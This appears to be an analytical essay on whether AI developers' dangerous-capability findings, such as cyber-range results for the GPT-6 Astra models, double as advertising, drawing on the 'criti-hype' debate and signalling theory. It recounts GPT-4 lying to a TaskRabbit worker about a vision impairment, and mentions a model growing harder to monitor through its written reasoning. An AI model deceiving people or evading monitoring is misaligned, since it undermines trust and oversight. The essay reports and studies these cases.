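# Dangerous capability findings as advertisements for AI models

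## What developers report about dangerous capabilities, and who reads it

A dangerous capability finding is a published result that an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack or work towards a biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish such findings about their own products, often in the week they go on sale. The skill that makes a model dangerous can also be the skill that customers pay for. This differs from the hazards that drug makers disclose, because a drug's side effects are usually separate from its benefits.

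Critics argue that a warning about a model's dangerous capabilities works as an advertisement, because anyone who believes that the model can break into a well-defended network also believes that it is powerful. Others answer that governments and security teams cannot prepare for a hazard that nobody discloses. The two positions are compatible, because even an accurate and sincere warning can lead an audience to think a model is more powerful or to pay more for it. The size of this advertising effect depends on what the findings contain and who acts on them.

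### How evaluators measure the danger

Evaluators test hacking skill on tasks of increasing length. The shortest are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak program and retrieves hidden text as proof. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, uses expert-level puzzles that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, solved 73% of them. Other benchmarks go further and test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

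Evaluators also build cyber ranges, because a puzzle tests only one skill and a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. A cyber range is a simulated company network that a model has to take over from start to finish. One AISI range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.

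These tests mostly measure what a model does alone. Uplift is how much better or faster a person does a harmful task with the model than without it, and it matters most in biology, where someone still has to do the laboratory work. An uplift trial gives two groups of similar people the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and compares how far they get. One group has the model, and the other has only ordinary resources such as a search engine. Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers also test models with questions about laboratory problems and compare their scores with those of human specialists. Both methods test something far removed from the harm itself. Answering questions about laboratory work is very different from making a weapon, whereas taking over a simulated network is fairly similar to taking over a real one.

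### Where the findings appear

Most findings reach the public in a system card, the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card and a summary of the card, *Safety overview* (2026). The summary covers the model's hacking skill, its resistance to users who try to talk it out of its restrictions, and its behavior when it works unsupervised. It includes some unflattering findings, for instance that the model had become harder to monitor by reading its written reasoning.

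A system card usually reports its results against a safety framework, a standing document in which the developer sets out what level of capability will trigger what precautions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, every one of its member firms has published such a framework and identifies advanced cyber threats in it as a key risk. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" threshold and, above it, a "Critical" one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the definition. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

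- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them, with no human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from beginning to end against hardened targets when it has only a general goal to work from.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. In August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the forthcoming Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed its first Critical rating. The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards (the filters, refusals, monitoring and access rules that limit harmful use). But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and assigned the rating, so sceptics have reason to want an independent assessment.

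Some findings come from outside evaluators. Irregular, a firm that tests models against real security problems, worked with OpenAI to evaluate Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. AISI's results are particularly valuable in this dispute because it is a government institute, further removed from the developer's commercial interests.

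### The Zero Energy result

On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, an account of how OpenAI's two strongest models performed on AISI's hardest cyber range to date. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the task was to gain administrative control of the research part. AISI built the range over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for a model to discover. According to the abstract of the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could find a way in regardless.

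*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

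AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe what a member of the public could get from them. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other limits. The network had automated protection, but nobody monitored it or responded to the intrusion. One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most organisations' networks. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI thought that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could all have improved the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker (uplift), so the report is mainly evidence of what they can do alone.

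AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The results fit the condition about new attacks on hardened targets well, because the models received only an objective, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. A test on one simulated company cannot show that a model could defeat "many" real critical systems, and a network with only automated protection is a weaker test than one where security staff also respond to an intrusion. Still, a public body with no product to sell has confirmed the substance of OpenAI's claim, which makes this particular warning harder to dismiss as an advertisement.

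### A hazard notice and a performance figure

One reported finding is that GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network in every run, without human help, at a median cost of $168. A regulator learns from it how cheap an intrusion could become if someone obtained such a model without its safeguards. The NCSC took it that way in its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A company shopping for an AI system learns from the same finding that the model can work alone on a hard technical problem for fifteen hours and finish it.

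The comparison between the two models also serves as both a warning and an advertisement. GPT-6.2 Astra cut the median cost of a successful run by about 60% and the median time by nearly two-thirds. For a defender, this means attacks have become cheaper. OpenAI's product page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents greater efficiency at lower cost as the main selling point and has a heading for "Cybersecurity capabilities" a little below "Efficient workflows with cleaner code style". Even Henry de Zoete, the head of AISI, announced the result in words that would suit a sales brochure, saying the models "blew through" the institute's toughest tests at the first attempt.

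In the clearest case, OpenAI used the same score both as evidence of danger and to advertise its model. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives that score as an example of the evidence behind the Critical rating. It immediately adds that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, and describes a second test on flaws from the previous three months. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, puts the 100% in its opening sales paragraph, in the same sentence as a 99.9% score on a test of abstract reasoning and directly after a 98% score in advanced mathematics. It mentions the concern about training data much further down. The score on the recent flaws, which is probably the better measure, appears only in a table near the end, where GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%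 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

Few of the customers who read that opening paragraph could have used the skill it describes, because OpenAI tested the model without its production safeguards and the version on sale refuses to write even demonstration attacks. To an ordinary buyer, the 100% could matter only as a sign of general ability with software. It is a reasonable but imprecise sign, since finding a flaw in a program, like fixing an ordinary bug, means reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does and testing one guess after another. But the two skills do not improve at the same rate, and a software firm that used the gain in hacking to predict the gain in coding would have expected too much. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score on recent flaws rose sevenfold, while the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line, rose from 37.3% to 57.9%, and the score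 on the programming benchmark DeepSWE rose from 72.7% to 74.1%.

Biological uplift is further from what most customers buy. A bank or a law firm has no use for a model that helps a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and can infer little from that ability about how the model handles contracts or spreadsheets. OpenAI's choice of what to display is consistent with this. The tables on the GPT-6 Astra launch page include five cybersecurity benchmarks and none that measures help with biological weapons. They also cover ordinary biology and medicine, where the gains over the previous model were mostly small (from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, for example). Drug companies and research laboratories are an exception, since they want a model that knows biology. For other customers, a biological finding can still add to a general impression that the model is formidable, though less directly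 than a finding about code. If danger findings do advertise models, the cyber findings probably account for most of the effect.

### Who reads the findings

Investors want to know which developer is ahead and how much its lead is worth, and a finding that holds up under outside testing is useful evidence on both points. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a Futurum Group article that promises to assess market impact, discusses the Critical rating directly after the benchmark scores. An investor who believes an inflated finding pays too much for the company. Even if the finding is accurate, the dangerous model may bring delays, lawsuits and regulation, which reduce what the company is worth.

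Business customers read the findings both as buyers and as possible victims. As buyers, they may get a stronger tool, but they are also subject to the precautions that come with a dangerous model. OpenAI warned that its extra checks on Astra could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. As possible victims, customers may conclude that they need the model because attackers will soon have something like it. OpenAI makes a version of this case on the launch page, where it says that the same capabilities help defenders find weaknesses and make those weaknesses easier to exploit, so adapting is more urgent. The warning is therefore also a reason to buy the model, and a customer who misjudges it either buys protection against an exaggerated threat or stays exposed to a real one.

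Reporters and editors gain readers from a striking finding and lose little beyond some credibility if it later proves overblown. One headline can easily express both fear and admiration, as in the news story by Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Headline writers also choose which results to feature. The headline on Constantin's article about Zero Energy used the five-hour run, about a third of the median time, although the article gives the median and says that the safeguards were off. Zorz, writing for security professionals, gave the caveats their own section. People who read only the two headlines could come away with a quite different idea of the test from people who read the articles.

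Governments have the most varied interests. They defend public networks, and believing an accurate finding gives them time to prepare. The NCSC's advice to organisations to reassess their resilience is an attempt to use that time. As regulators, governments can err by writing rules for a hazard that developers have exaggerated or by leaving a real one unregulated. They are also customers, and a defence ministry or an intelligence agency may want the capability that the finding describes as a danger. Such a buyer can read the warning itself as a description of the model's performance.

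## The criti-hype argument, premise by premise

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He was complaining more about critics of technology than about the companies they criticised. He thought many critics accepted a company's inflated claims about its product and spread them for free, predicting a disaster where the company had promised a revolution.

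### How the word moved from critics to sellers

Two of Vinsel's examples came from the debate about social media. *The Social Dilemma* is a 2020 documentary in which former technology workers describe how the platforms manipulate their users. Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* is about companies that collect data on people to predict and steer what they do. Those companies make money by persuading advertisers that the steering works. A critic who warns that Facebook can control its users' behaviour has therefore accepted Facebook's pitch to advertisers, and the warning is exaggerated if the pitch is.

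The writer Cory Doctorow took up the idea in the same year. He has since mocked the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps "flogging to investors", as Belshaw recounts in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. The "ray" is the overblown claim that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. In this version the audience is investors, but Zuckerberg only boasts about the technology, and the warnings come from other people.

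Vice moved the meaning of "criti-hype" closer to sellers who warn of danger. Introducing a podcast interview with Vinsel, its technology desk, Motherboard, listed social media, biogenetics and AI as things that could ruin us all, then added that this is "what people tell you when they're selling something". Motherboard also admitted that it was often fond of such doom itself, which is closer to what Vinsel had meant.

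In the debate over AI and human extinction, technology executives joined in the warnings, so "criti-hype" could now describe sellers talking about their own field. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, but researchers who study the harms AI already causes objected that it favoured speculative risks. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records "criti-hype" as one of the terms such critics used against people who worry about uncontrollable AI. Another was "wishful worries", which the historian David Brock defined as "problems that it would be nice to have". Vinsel kept to his original target. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he was still complaining in 2024 about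 academics who study the latest hyped technology and neglect existing harms.

A case from 2023 shows both uses of the word at once. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 said the model had hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold the story on television and in a newspaper as evidence that AI can manipulate people. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares the story with the transcripts of the test, in which researchers told the model to hire someone, gave it an account, a false name and a credit card, and nudged it when it lost track of the job. The system card mentioned none of this. The model did make up the excuse, so the finding had some substance, but readers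 were left thinking the model had shown more initiative than it had. OpenAI's omission inflated the story, and Harari, a critic with a large audience, then spread it for free, as Vinsel described.

Sceptical readers also have to check different things when the argument is aimed at developers rather than critics. A critic who repeats a company's press release knows no more than the public, and anyone can ask for the evidence. When a developer tests its own model, it has information that readers lack, and they need either the transcripts or an outside evaluator with access to the model to check its findings.

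### The five premises

Applied to AI developers, the argument runs as follows:

1. A dangerous capability finding implies that the model is powerful in general.
2. Audiences believe such a finding more readily than they would believe a boast.
3. People who believe it respond by paying more for the model, investing more in the developer or deferring more to its opinions.
4. The developer gains more from these responses than the finding costs it.
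5. Developers therefore publish such findings, or inflate them.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that a dangerous AI must also be generally powerful: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". This inference is a poor guide to the product, since GPT-6 Astra improved far more at hacking than at programming. But an advertisement can work even if it relies on a bad inference, so the premise only requires that enough buyers and investors reason this way.

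A forecast that AI may kill everyone is about the whole technology, so if it impresses investors, every developer benefits. A dangerous capability finding is about one model, often compared with its predecessor, and can lead a customer to switch companies. An individual developer therefore has much more to gain from a finding than from a forecast. Much of the 2026 debate has been about extinction forecasts, and evidence about their effect does not automatically apply to measured findings.

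Warnings are supposed to be more credible than boasts because every seller boasts, while a seller who reports a hazard seems to be speaking against its own interest. (Signalling theory sets out when a statement or act should persuade.) Bristow and colleagues mention a related bias, a widespread tendency to see pessimists as intelligent and optimists as naive. They use it to explain why doom suits media companies, but it would also help a developer that issues warnings. This premise may weaken as the criti-hype argument spreads, because people who have learned to hear a warning as a sales pitch have less reason to trust it more than a boast. By September 2026 the suspicion was familiar enough that a wire report in Fortune, *Gambling with our lives* (2026), mentioned in passing that sceptics see such warnings as a push to make products seem all-powerful.

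A warning could still advertise a model if people trusted it no more than a boast, since boasts sell things too. The premise that warnings are more credible than boasts is needed only to explain why a developer would choose to warn rather than boast, given that warnings can alarm regulators.

The third premise covers several kinds of response, which can occur separately. A hospital might believe that a model is extremely powerful and refuse to give it access to patient records. An official might defer to a developer's views on safety but buy from its rival. Bristow and colleagues add job applicants, since work on a technology that could end the world sounds important and prestigious. That is plausible, and it could considerably help companies that compete for a small number of researchers, but it is hard to separate from the ordinary appeal of working at a successful laboratory.

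Advocates of the argument have given least attention to how a warning can hurt the developer. Serazio fairly describes the possible gain by pointing to the trillion-dollar share offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic have in view. A full account would also subtract delayed releases (Astra's, for example), lost customers, lawsuits and stricter rules. It would also compare the warning with what the developer could have done instead. If OpenAI could have won the same admiration by publishing its hacking scores as plain benchmark results, with no talk of danger, then the warning would have added nothing to sales, and any harm it did to the company would have been a net loss.

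### Effect and motive

The first four premises are about effects, so researchers could test them without knowing developers' motives, for instance by showing a finding to some buyers but not others, or by tracking share prices and contracts after publication. Only the last premise, that developers publish or inflate findings because it pays, is about motive.

The effect of publishing a finding can differ from the motive for publishing it. A company might publish a finding purely to warn people and make a great deal of money from it, or publish one to attract customers and get sued. The word "therefore" in the last premise obscures this difference. Profit is only weak evidence of a profit motive, since companies also profit from things they would have done anyway.

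Money could also shape the warnings without anyone setting out to advertise. *The psychology of AI doom* describes people who start with mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist over time. The same could happen inside a company. A team whose frightening result makes the news may get more staff and describe its next result a little more vividly, and investors may put more money into developers with the most striking findings. Published findings would then become more alarming without anyone choosing to deceive. Interviews about sincerity would not detect this, because everyone interviewed could truthfully say they believed what they wrote.

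Whether a developer inflated a finding is also a separate question from why it published the finding, and outsiders can often answer the first with evidence about the model. AISI's tests supported OpenAI's claim about the Astra models, while the TaskRabbit transcripts showed that the GPT-4 system card had left out details readers needed. Neither result settles why OpenAI wrote what it did. In its strict sense, "criti-hype" covers only warnings that spread an inflated account, so an accurate warning can help sell a model without being criti-hype.

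Critics who suspect a commercial motive often point to timing. Stan reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026) that, within a fortnight in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI, released new flagship models and filed for share offerings. A company that wanted to look powerful to investors might well behave like this, but so might a company that grew more worried as its models improved, because the improvement would lead to the new product and the worry at the same time. Timing is even weaker evidence of a commercial motive when the findings appear in a system card, since the card normally comes out with the model.

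Where a developer puts a finding is more informative. OpenAI put a perfect hacking score at the top of the GPT-6 Astra launch page, so somebody there evidently thought it would help sell the model. That placement is good evidence of how OpenAI used the result, but not of why it ran the test or adopted its safety framework.

### Distraction, regulation and unreal dangers

The title of Thomas Germain's 2026 BBC article, "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", makes a claim about motive. In the article, the linguist Emily Bender accuses developers of exaggerating, calling their warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She also says the companies want people to look away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour, which is the headline point of Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

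The distraction claim is about what the public neglects, so its truth doesn't depend on whether warnings help sell models. Even if they do, people can worry about several things at once. Bristow and colleagues mention attempts to measure whether concern about extinction competes with concern about present harms for money and attention, which is the right way to settle the question. The claim fits some warnings better than others. A forecast of extinction might draw attention away from a data centre's water use. But a finding that a current model can take over a company's network describes a security problem for this year, so it is odd to call it a distraction from the present.

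On regulation, critics say that frightening officials lets large companies shape the rules, and Bristow and colleagues describe several ways this might happen. Executives may dominate the discussion because they seem to be the only people who understand the threat. Complicated rules may burden small companies more than large ones. Or a company may call for limits on hypothetical future systems and so avoid limits on what it already sells. These complaints are in tension, since some critics fear too much regulation and others too little, but a company could push for more regulation in one country and less in another.

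The venture capital firm a16z made the complaint by comparing warnings about AI to the campaign for Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol. Economists call the sincere reformers in such a campaign "Baptists" and the people who stand to profit from the ban "bootleggers". a16z argued that some of the people who warn about AI are bootleggers posing as Baptists. The firm had its own interest in the debate, since it invests in technology companies and was arguing against new AI restrictions. Bootleggers profit from the ban itself, and a developer could likewise gain from a licensing rule even if its warnings frightened buyers away. It could also lose from such a rule if the rule fell hardest on the most capable models.

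Another premise is that the dangers are unreal. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, says that the catastrophe in his title "is not coming" and that everyone selling that story "is selling you something". The second claim is about the people who disagree with him. Their interest in selling something is a good reason to check their warnings, but not to conclude that the warnings are false. Locksmiths, for example, profit from warnings about burglary even though burglary is a real risk.

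Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, makes a more careful case. Ball argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on the public by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations lie beyond ordinary comprehension, so that the danger becomes proof of their genius. But he adds that these men "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He claims that the warnings exaggerate the danger and flatter the companies, but on his account they can still be entirely sincere.

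People who reject one AI danger often accept another. In their book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "doomers", who expect catastrophe, are the flip side of "boosters", who expect paradise. The Lawyers, Guns & Money review *What to Fear with AI* (2026) partly agrees. The reviewer doesn't fear sentient machines but does fear the industry's stated intention to throw millions of people out of work. By Vinsel's original standard, that fear needs checking too, because AI companies' pitch to employers includes a promise to replace workers.

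The criti-hype argument can hold even if the danger is real, and it is probably stronger if so. Customers who use the product or evaluators who test it may expose an exaggerated claim. AISI's Zero Energy result should persuade a buyer more than any claim that only OpenAI had checked.

### Coxon's resignation and the sincere advertisement

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The post had more than 100 million views within a day or so.

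Coxon had reason to expect disbelief, but he also had some evidence against it. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he could have kept any of his equity, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, which weakens the point a little because a general belief in the power of AI could raise OpenAI's value too. But someone trying to enrich himself would be unlikely to do it this way. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), backed him up. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which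 few marketing departments would have approved as a public statement.

All this is fairly strong evidence that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they wrote, and it counts against the idea that staff don't believe their own extinction warnings. It is weaker evidence about the companies, which decide what to publish and how to present it, and can use their employees' honest fears commercially. It provides almost no evidence about the warnings' effect. Coxon predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight", and an investor could take the second half of that phrase as a reason to buy shares, whatever Coxon intended.

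Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, quotes the line about the marketing stunt and replies that real risks and real rewards from a share offering are "not mutually exclusive". He adds that the warnings are part of the sell, "intentional or not". Serazio is right on the logic, because a warning's effect on its audience doesn't depend on the speaker's sincerity. Coxon's denial, however honest, therefore cannot refute the claim that his post helped to sell AI.

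But without a claim about motive, Serazio's argument depends on showing that the effect exists, and the article mostly shows that companies would benefit if it did. AI companies have promised extraordinary returns and need people to believe in an extraordinary technology. That incentive doesn't show that buyers and investors respond to talk of extinction as he supposes. Serazio notes that the open letter of March 2023 came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. This suggests that alarm did not scare investors off, but it isn't evidence that alarm attracted them, because the products were improving and finding customers over the same years.

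The paper by Bristow and colleagues is an example of how easily writers can miss the step from incentive to effect. Early on, they list whether AI companies benefit from attention to existential risk as a point of disagreement. A few pages later they state flatly that such talk benefits technology companies, and support this mainly with commentary by other writers. They also report that some critics want safety researchers to concede the benefit "regardless of the validity" of the concern. That request is reasonable if the benefit is real, and it properly separates the benefit from the truth of the warning, but a researcher could fairly ask for the benefit to be measured first.

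Some of Serazio's own research seems to count against the argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials he describes show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. AI companies seem to sell convenience when they pay for airtime and control every word. Claims of danger may not help sell AI to the general public, or they may help only when they do not look like advertising. In the second case, a company would keep them out of commercials and leave them to system cards, interviews and the news.

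## When a warning is more credible than a boast

The criti-hype argument assumes that people believe a warning more readily than a boast because it looks like an admission. Since the 1970s, economists have modelled when people should believe someone who has something to sell, and their work supports only part of that assumption. In these models, a claim is credible if making it falsely would badly hurt the speaker, or if others could easily expose it as false. Whether it sounds like praise or a warning matters much less.

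### What talk alone can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that listeners cannot check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a speaker who knows a fact and a listener who must act on it, where the two want somewhat different things. The speaker can then convey only a range in which the truth lies. Crawford and Sobel also showed that talk becomes more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

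Suppose the severity of a new hacking threat lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A government agency wants its response to match the severity. The developer knows the severity and wants a response 0.1 stronger. The developer cannot credibly report the exact figure, because the agency knows it would gain by exaggerating a little. But it can honestly say "low" or "high" if the boundary between the two words falls in the right place. If the boundary is at *a*, the agency answers "low" with the midpoint of the lower range, *a*/2, and "high" with the midpoint of the upper range, (1 + *a*)/2. When the severity is exactly *a*, the developer must have no preference between the two words, so the response it wants, *a* + 0.1, must lie halfway between the agency's two responses. The boundary is therefore 0.3, and "high" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, which is vague but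 still useful. If the developer wanted a response 0.25 or more above the agency's, no boundary would work and the agency would learn nothing.

A developer wants investors to think its model is powerful whether or not it is, so they should give its unsupported claims no weight. This applies to warnings as much as to boasts, as long as investors value the power that a warning implies. The developer shares more interests with a government that defends networks, since it also suffers if criminals use its model to rob its customers. The same warning could therefore be informative to the NCSC but not to a shareholder. But both read the same system card, so the reward from investors gives the developer a reason to exaggerate to everyone, and the agency has to allow for that too.

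### Why withholding a model proves little by itself

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how an act can persuade when words cannot. In the paper, employers cannot tell in advance which applicants are productive. In its numerical example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group one half. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't study, because education would cost them 1.5 and raise their pay by only 1. The more productive workers do, because it costs them only 0.75. Education then identifies the more productive workers, even though it doesn't make anyone more productive in the example.

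Economists call such an act a costly signal. It persuades because it would not be worthwhile for a speaker who lacked the quality in question. This depends on what Spence called "a critical assumption", that the signal is less costly for people who have the quality. Otherwise, it cannot distinguish them from people who lack it.

Withholding a model because of its dangers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, looks like a costly signal because the developer gives up sales. To use invented figures, suppose investors would value a developer at 100 if they knew its model was strong and at 40 if they knew it was weak, and that 30% of developers have strong models. If everyone boasts and nobody can check, investors value every developer at the average, 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58. Weak developers are then valued at 18 more than if investors knew the truth and strong ones at 42 less, so the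 strong ones want a way to stand out.

Now suppose withholding a model costs a strong developer 20 and a weak one only 5, because a better model would have sold more. If investors take withholding as proof of strength, they pay 100 for a developer that withholds and 40 for one that doesn't. The strong developer nets 80 from withholding and the weak one nets 95. Both get more than the 40 they would get by releasing, so both withhold, and investors are wrong about the 70% of developers that are weak.

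Investors who notice this will go back to paying 58. A weak developer that withholds its model still nets 53, but a strong one nets 38, less than the 40 it could get by selling openly and letting everyone think it is weak, so strong developers would stop withholding first. Withholding costs a weak developer less than a strong one, the reverse of what Spence required, so with these costs there is no stable outcome in which strong developers withhold their models to prove their strength.

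Withholding a strong model could sometimes cost a developer less than withholding a weak one. A developer with a strong model but too few computers to serve many customers loses little by restricting access, while a developer whose only product is a weak model might lose all its revenue. To infer anything from a withheld model, an outsider therefore has to estimate what the same decision would have cost a developer with a weaker model, rather than looking only at how much this developer gave up.

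### The chance of exposure

A bluff becomes riskier if outsiders might expose it. Let *q* be the chance that they do. After exposure the price falls back to 40, and the bluffer also pays a penalty of 50. A weak developer that withholds its model then faces these possibilities:

- if nobody exposes the bluff, it nets 100 − 5 = 95;
- if somebody does, it nets 40 − 5 − 50 = −15;
- on average it nets 95(1 − *q*) − 15*q*, which simplifies to 95 − 110*q*.

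A weak developer gets 40 by being honest and 95 − 110*q* by bluffing, and the two are equal when *q* is one half. Above that point, only strong developers withhold, so investors are right to believe them. Strong developers then net 80, compared with the 58 they got when everyone boasted.

Without a penalty, outsiders would have to expose about 92% of bluffs to deter them, but with a penalty of 160 they would need to expose only a quarter. The penalty could include lost customers, disbelief at the developer's next announcement and, if the false claim reached investors, legal liability. Spence was writing about job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI developers publish findings every few months and have a reputation to lose, but they lose it only if their false claims are exposed, which also depends on *q*.

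The same check would make a boast nearly as credible. A weak developer that falsely boasts doesn't spend the 5 on withholding, so its average payoff is 100 − 110*q*, and the false boast stops being profitable when *q* reaches about 55%. Withholding therefore lowers the chance of exposure needed to deter a false claim by only five percentage points, and it costs every strong developer 20. If outsiders can check the claim reasonably well, a strong developer would do better to publish its scores and sell the model.

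Withholding a model may also make a false claim about it less likely to be exposed, because customers can't try it, whereas they quickly find out whether a model on sale can do what the developer promised. Suppose customers would expose a false boast about a released model 90% of the time, and outsiders would expose a false warning about a withheld one only 20% of the time. The false boast would then net 1 on average and the false warning 73. On those figures, investors should believe the boast and doubt the warning, contrary to the assumption behind the criti-hype argument.

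### Admissions that pay

People may not reason like the investors in these models. Some evidence suggests that they trust speakers more when the speakers seem to argue against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment by the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken suggested that this happens because listeners who expect a speaker to be biased, and then hear the opposite of what they expected, tend to conclude that the facts compelled the speaker to say it.

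American courts reason in a similar way. They usually exclude reports of what somebody said outside court, but when that person cannot testify, they make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true.

This extra credibility depends on what listeners think the speaker has to lose. The criminal gained nothing from stronger prosecutors, but a developer may gain investment from a frightening test result. Listeners who know this have no reason to treat the result as an admission. Paradoxically, the warning benefits the developer only while people think it doesn't. If everyone recognized the benefit, it would disappear, and the warning would look like an honest admission again.

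A warning can make a developer rich and still be good evidence, provided that a developer with a weak model would have lost by issuing it. Education can work the same way in hiring. Productive workers profit from their education, and employers are still right to treat it as evidence of productivity because less productive workers would have lost by copying them. Critics who show that a warning was profitable have therefore shown that it was not an admission against the developer's interest. To show that it was also unreliable, they need to argue that a developer with a weak model could have made the same profit.

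As more developers issue warnings, each warning becomes weaker evidence. Bayes' rule revises a belief by multiplying its odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. If 30% of developers are strong, the odds that any one of them is strong are 3 to 7. Suppose strong developers issue warnings 80% of the time and weak ones 20%. Strong developers are then four times as likely as weak ones to issue a warning, so a warning raises the odds to 12 to 7, a probability of 12/19, or 63%. At the values used above, investors would pay about 78.

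Now suppose weak developers see this and start issuing warnings too. Strong developers warn 90% of the time and weak ones 75%. Strong developers are then only 1.2 times as likely to warn as weak ones, so the odds that a developer who warns is strong become 3.6 to 7, and investors' belief that it is strong rises from 30% to just 34%. They would pay about 60, barely more than the 58 they paid when everyone boasted. If the ratio fell to 1, the warning would be what Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls neutral news, and should change nobody's mind.

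Once every new model from every developer receives the same alarming label, the label no longer helps anyone choose between them, even if it is accurate each time.

The developers still have a reason to keep warning, though. In the second case, silence is 2.5 times as likely from a weak developer as from a strong one, so belief in a silent developer's strength falls to about 15%. Investors would pay it 49, compared with 60 for one that warns. A warning that impresses almost nobody can therefore be worth issuing, because silence would look worse. This kind of advertising effect would be hard to see in the reaction to any single announcement.

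### Facts that a seller can show or hide

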